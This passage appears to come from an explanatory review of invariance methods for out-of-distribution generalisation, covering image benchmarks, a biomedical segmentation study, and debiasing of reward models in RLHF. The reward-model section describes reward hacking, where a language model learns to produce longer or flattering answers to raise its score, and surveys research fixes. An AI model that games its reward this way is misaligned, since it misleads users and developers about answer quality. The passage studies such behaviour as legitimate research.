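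Averaging within a dataset can hide failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar test images on which the usual pattern reverses, and found groups that sometimes covered more than half of the test set. In the digits example, suppose colour agrees with the label for 90% of one group, which makes up four fifths of the test images, and for 20% of the rest. Colour then agrees with the label 76% of the time overall, so relying on it slightly raises total accuracy, even though it gives the wrong label for 80% of the smaller group. A search for bad subsets will tend to find some in any varied dataset, but large groups of similar images are harder to explain as an accident of the search.

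These criticisms explain why ordinary training wins on most benchmarks, but they don't show whether existing invariance methods would win on better ones or how often spurious features reverse in practice. If a hospital's future data differ from its past data mainly in the way that PACS styles differ from one another, the benchmark is a fair guide and ordinary training is a sensible choice.

### Has the model already seen the test styles?

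Leaving out the sketches in PACS keeps them out of the final stage of training, but a pretrained model may have already seen millions of other sketches during pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this matters for CLIP. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as paintings, clip art and sketches. They used it to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images.

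According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, a CLIP model trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions, performing at about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs. CLIP's success on these styles therefore seems to come largely from training on them, so its 98.6% on PACS is poor evidence that it can handle a new style.

This hardly matters to a developer who needs to classify sketches, because the model works, but it does matter when the new environment is unlike anything on the web, such as images from an experimental scanner. It also complicates comparisons between methods. A penalty that removes style information may look harmful simply because pretraining has already taught the model to use that information well.

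### Where invariance methods do win

Some methods also beat ordinary training on real images, though by less than on the coloured digits. In DomainBed's results with training-environment validation, the adversary scored 78.7% on VLCS, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training, and MMD scored 49.3% on Terra Incognita, compared with 47.2%. Both differences are larger than the standard errors, but with five methods and seven datasets, a few such differences are likely by chance.

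The evidence for selective matching is stronger. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the alignment penalty from their full method, accuracy on PACS fell by four points, to 86.9%. But the full method was only about two points more accurate than the same network without any of their extra terms.

Pei and colleagues train on almost exactly the marginal-independence objective. They estimate I(Z;E) and I(Z;Y) from kernel matrices, then lower the first and raise the second. They increase the weights of these terms gradually, so that the network learns to classify before the penalty takes effect. They report better results than leading methods on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. But their loss has six parts, including one that mixes the styles of different images, so these results don't show that independence alone caused the improvement.

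*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial features with a spurious relation to the label to clinical data, then reversed that relation in the test environment. Invariance methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the spurious relation was so strong that ordinary training relied on it entirely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added feature.

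Methods that were not designed for reversal also fail under it. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to give each class a compact, well-separated representation. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, its accuracy was 46.8%, and 10.9% for waterbirds on land. They also prove that a representation based entirely on the background can meet an added requirement modelled on IRM, that the same way of encoding the classes be optimal in every training environment.

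### A biomedical test of invariant features

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ready-made invariant representation is enough for segmentation, which means marking the region that an organ or tumour occupies in a 3D scan. The study used a frozen network called anatomix, whose features stay nearly the same when the scanner or scan type changes. Its developers trained it only on synthetic images, so its training set could not have included the test data.

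The researchers trained segmentation networks on these features alone, on the features together with the original image, and on both while randomly hiding half of the input channels at each step. The table gives validation scores for the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

| Change between training and test | Features only | Features and image | Features and image, half hidden |
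|---|---|---|---|
| CT to MRI, abdomen | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| New type of MRI, brain tumours | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CT to MRI, brain vessels | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Milder to severe heart disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| New imaging phase, abdomen | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| New hospital, prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Training on the invariant features alone did not consistently beat training on the image alone with strong augmentation. Adding the image to the features did not reliably help either, because the network relied on the image and made little use of the features. Hiding channels at random forced it to use both. On the final test data, the full method beat ordinary training on the image in all six cases, by 1.7 points (prostate) to 23.2 points (brain vessels). With only five training patients, it scored 53.4 on abdominal scans, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training and 37.8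 for the next-best method.

On five of the six datasets, the full method's validation and test scores differ by less than five points, so the validation scans may also have come from the new environments. The exception is the new imaging phase, where the score fell from 60.6 in validation to 46.0 in the test. If the validation scans did come from the new environments, using them to choose what share of the channels to hide was a form of oracle selection. Diaz and colleagues report that hiding half the channels on every dataset, with no tuning, still beat the competing methods, which reduces this concern.

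They also prove that invariant features alone impose a ceiling. If the image contains information about the label that the stable features X_s lack, then in every environment e

H_e(Y | X_s, image) < H(Y | X_s)

The best predictor that uses both stable and unstable features is therefore better than the best one that uses only stable features, but it may differ between environments. In the reversed coloured digits, someone who knew about the reversal could reach 90% accuracy by predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, but a model with fixed weights cannot detect the reversal. The proof shows that the discarded information is useful, and the experiments suggest that some of it remains useful across scanners and hospitals. The study compared only methods that need no environment labels, so it did not test IRM or adversarial training on these scans.

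## Has the objective been applied to language models and reward models?

Researchers have applied it to both, mostly with small models, and the work since 2025 has concentrated on reward models. A *reward model* gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the answer they prefer. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual model of these choices is

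P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. If long or flattering answers tended to win in the training pairs, the reward model may give such answers higher scores even when they are no better, and the language model then learns to write longer or more flattering answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

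Length and flattery are *nuisance variables*, meaning that they change the answer but should not change its score. A developer can measure length by counting words, so a penalty can compare long and short answers within a single dataset. The nuisance N replaces the environment E in the independence conditions. But the developer has to name the nuisance first, which isn't necessary with environment labels, as with the coloured digits.

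The unseen environment is also unusual because training the language model creates it. As the language model learns to raise its score, its answers drift away from those in the preference data, and the reward model has to score kinds of answer that the data doesn't contain.

### Early experiments on text

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* tested penalties of this kind on BERT, an early language model. In one test, the researchers attached meaningless markers to the words "the" and "a" in product reviews, so that the markers partly predicted the star rating. They then switched the markers and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The rating causes the text here, so class-conditional independence is the suitable condition. Enforcing it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8%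 at best, and strong versions of that penalty lowered accuracy.

The nuisance in a second test was the sentiment of real reviews, which agreed with the label 30% of the time in training and more often in some test sets. When the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, ordinary training did worse than chance once the agreement reached 80%. The penalty that suited the causal structure made accuracy much more stable, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. When the task was to recognise clothing reviews, the marginal penalty, which was the wrong one for that task, made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were with no penalty. The researchers set the strength of these spurious relations and knew the causal direction, which developers often do not know.

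*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applied invariant risk minimisation to the basic task of predicting a missing word. The network has one output layer for each environment and averages the layers' predictions. Training alternates between environments, and each update changes the shared network and the output layer for that environment. In theory, this settles on a classifier that is optimal in every environment.

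One experiment tested the objective on gender bias in a language model by leaving part of a Wikipedia dataset unchanged and swapping the gendered words in the rest. Ordinary training removed the model's preference for "he" or "she" only when the two parts were about the same size. The invariant method worked as well when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the unchanged part.

The gains were smaller with natural environments. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 kinds of text, such as news and film subtitles, and tested on nine others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. For the smaller of their two models, perplexity fell from 26.0 to 20.3 on familiar kinds of text but only from 31.5 to 30.3 on new ones, so most of the benefit was on familiar text.

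### Making the reward independent of a nuisance

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, brought the MMD penalty to reward models. They sort answers into bins by the nuisance, for example 10 to 30 bins for length, and minimise

(preference loss) + λ · Σ over pairs of bins MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

One version of the penalty enforces marginal independence, r ⟂ N. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which enforces class-conditional independence. Reward models of both kinds were trained from Llama-3 8B and used to train language models, and the results were compared with those of standard reward training on four biases.

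In the flattery experiment, 80% of training pairs had "Yes, you are right" added to the preferred answer, and the other 20% had it added to the rejected answer. After standard training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. This share fell to 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the class-conditional penalty.

The ranking fits the theory. Answers with the phrase are preferred 80% of the time, so a score that measured only correctness would be higher on average for them. Such a score violates marginal independence but can satisfy class-conditional independence.

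The size of the improvement is less certain, because a prompt counts only if all 50 answers to it contain the phrase. A figure of 19.8% could mean that the phrase appears in anywhere from 20% to 98% of individual answers. The user's suggestion was correct in every prompt, so the test measures a verbal habit, not a willingness to agree with mistakes.

**Irrelevant topics.** In three sets of reviews, the researchers made every positive example mention a particular topic, such as food. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention the topic, and the size of the bias towards one label when it appears, each averaged over three topics:

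| Reward training | Yelp, accuracy | Yelp, bias | IMDB, accuracy | IMDB, bias | Amazon, accuracy | Amazon, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 13.9 | 73.9% | 18.2 | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Marginal | 97.7% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 11.7 | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Class-conditional | 98.6% | 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.2 | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The class-conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it also lowered accuracy to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. Random guesses are unbiased, so part of the reduction in bias on IMDB may reflect worse predictions. The penalty may have been too strong there, since its weight was 0.3, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets.

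In the discrimination experiment, the nuisance was a combination of age, gender and race, in 60 bins. On questions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, the average effect of these attributes on the model's decisions fell from 0.121 with standard training to 0.084 with the class-conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. But when a name was the only clue to gender, the class-conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

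At the same answer length, models trained with either penalty had higher win rates than models given standard training with a deduction for each word. Wang and colleagues compared 60 models with 56 baselines, so a single lucky setting is unlikely to explain the difference.

### When length is a sign of quality

Thoroughness often makes an answer longer. Suppose that 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good, and that long and short answers are equally common. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error then implies that a reward model that classifies answers as good or bad under marginal independence from length misclassifies at least 20% of them, even if quality can be determined perfectly from the text.

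Class-conditional independence avoids this problem if the human labels are accurate, but not if the annotators were biased towards long answers. Suppose now that half of the answers are good, whatever their length, and that annotators approve 90% of good long answers, 70% of good short ones, 50% of bad long ones and 10% of bad short ones. Among approved answers, 87.5% of the short ones are good but only 64% of the long ones, because a short answer had to be better to be approved. A score that measured true quality would therefore violate class-conditional independence, although it would satisfy marginal independence.

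Real preference data probably contain both effects, in which case true quality satisfies neither condition. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* describes a related problem. A counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore any part of the text that a nuisance changes, even if that part affects the label and is useful in every environment. For example, if enthusiasm makes a reviewer write in more helpful detail, the predictor has to ignore the added detail.

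Some reward models already overcorrect for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words, padded versions of them of about 477 words, and incorrect answers. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to prefer an incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

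Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published correction that reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, when answers to the same prompt were compared, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones on one benchmark, and all five favoured longer ones on another. The MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues also pools prompts, so it could leave the same kind of bias.

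### Competing fixes

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose DIR, which comes closest to the objective in its original form:

maximise I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; nuisance)

The first term becomes the usual preference loss. For the second, a small network predicts the nuisance, such as which of the two answers is longer, from the reward model's last hidden layer. The penalty is how much better the network predicts the true value of the nuisance than a value taken from a random example. If the network's probabilities are right, this penalty is an upper bound on the information the hidden layer contains about the nuisance. But a network that gives the same probabilities for every input makes the penalty zero whatever the hidden layer contains, so a low penalty is no better evidence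 that the information has been removed than an adversary's failure to predict the nuisance.

DIR reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, so length accounted for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%. A language model trained with DIR averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, the trivia test TriviaQA. Without TriviaQA, the difference is 0.9 points.

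An information bottleneck needs no named nuisance. Li and colleagues compared DIR with a reward model of this type, InfoRM, after adding a flattering phrase to some of the training data. In the affected pairs, the phrase was in the preferred answer 70% of the time. The table shows accuracy when the phrase appears in the worse answer:

| Share of training data with the phrase | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
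|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

InfoRM achieved at least two thirds of DIR's improvement without any information about the phrase. DIR was also less effective when used against two biases at once. In the 40% setting, adding a length penalty lowered its accuracy on this test from 88.6% to 84.4%.

The comparison leaves out the MMD method because its code was not public. The method matches bins of the nuisance to one another, but Li and colleagues mistakenly criticise it for matching preferred answers to rejected ones, which would erase the preference.

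Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the representation into two parts and compute the reward from only the first. An adversary tries to predict the preference from the second part, and gradient reversal removes the information the adversary uses. The researchers report less sensitivity to length and flattery, but the objective does not clearly favour this outcome. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversarial term pushes length out of the second part. Another term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, which encourages the network to store length in the first part, where it can affect the reward.

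*Counterfactual data augmentation* changes the training examples instead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that does not require anyone to list the nuisances. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that the reward model learns not to prefer one irrelevant answer to another for its length or style.

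With a nine-billion-parameter model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. When a weaker model wrote the training examples, Crome's accuracy on reworded and otherwise disguised inputs was 67.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training and 64.7% for RRM. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training examples about quality, though adding examples labelled as ties improved results further. The supporting theorem assumes that quality does not cause the nuisance, which is false when thoroughness makes an answer longer.

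Two other approaches focus on what should determine the reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards answers from which a model can recover the prompt's intention, and reports a 3.6% gain in accuracy on a version of RewardBench. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the non-spurious factors can be identified even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. The proof needs assumptions about how the text is generated, because Mahajan and colleagues showed that stable features cannot be identified in general.

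### Nuisances that nobody has named

Fein and colleagues found two biases in current reward models that earlier work had not described. The models preferred answers in certain positions and were sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. A penalty on length or flattery would not have targeted either bias. They also tried a linear correction, which removes the direction in the network's last layer that separates biased from unbiased examples. This reduced the biases about length, position and expressions of uncertainty, but did not work well for flattery or writing style.

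Removing a named nuisance can even strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a deduction for each word or word fragment (token), and measured several things that the deduction did not target. From no deduction to the largest one:

| Measure | No deduction | Largest deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
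| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have judged the correction a success. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that expressing doubt makes responses longer, and reward models already tend to penalise expressions of doubt.

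Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule out this kind of substitution. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and vary only the starting language model. In one case the correction works, in another it works but increases a second bias, in a third the second bias cancels or outweighs the benefit, and in a fourth the correction removes too much. The test scores are identical in all four cases. Telling them apart requires examining the answers the language model writes after training, and measuring other features as well as the targeted one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to do this.

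That check covers only the features someone thought to measure. InfoRM and Crome do not need a list of nuisances, but their tests still used known ones, such as a flattering phrase or altered punctuation. Environment labels could help with features no one measured, because a nuisance whose relation to the preferences differs between groups of annotators would be detectable without anyone naming it first. None of these reward-model experiments divides the preference data into such groups.
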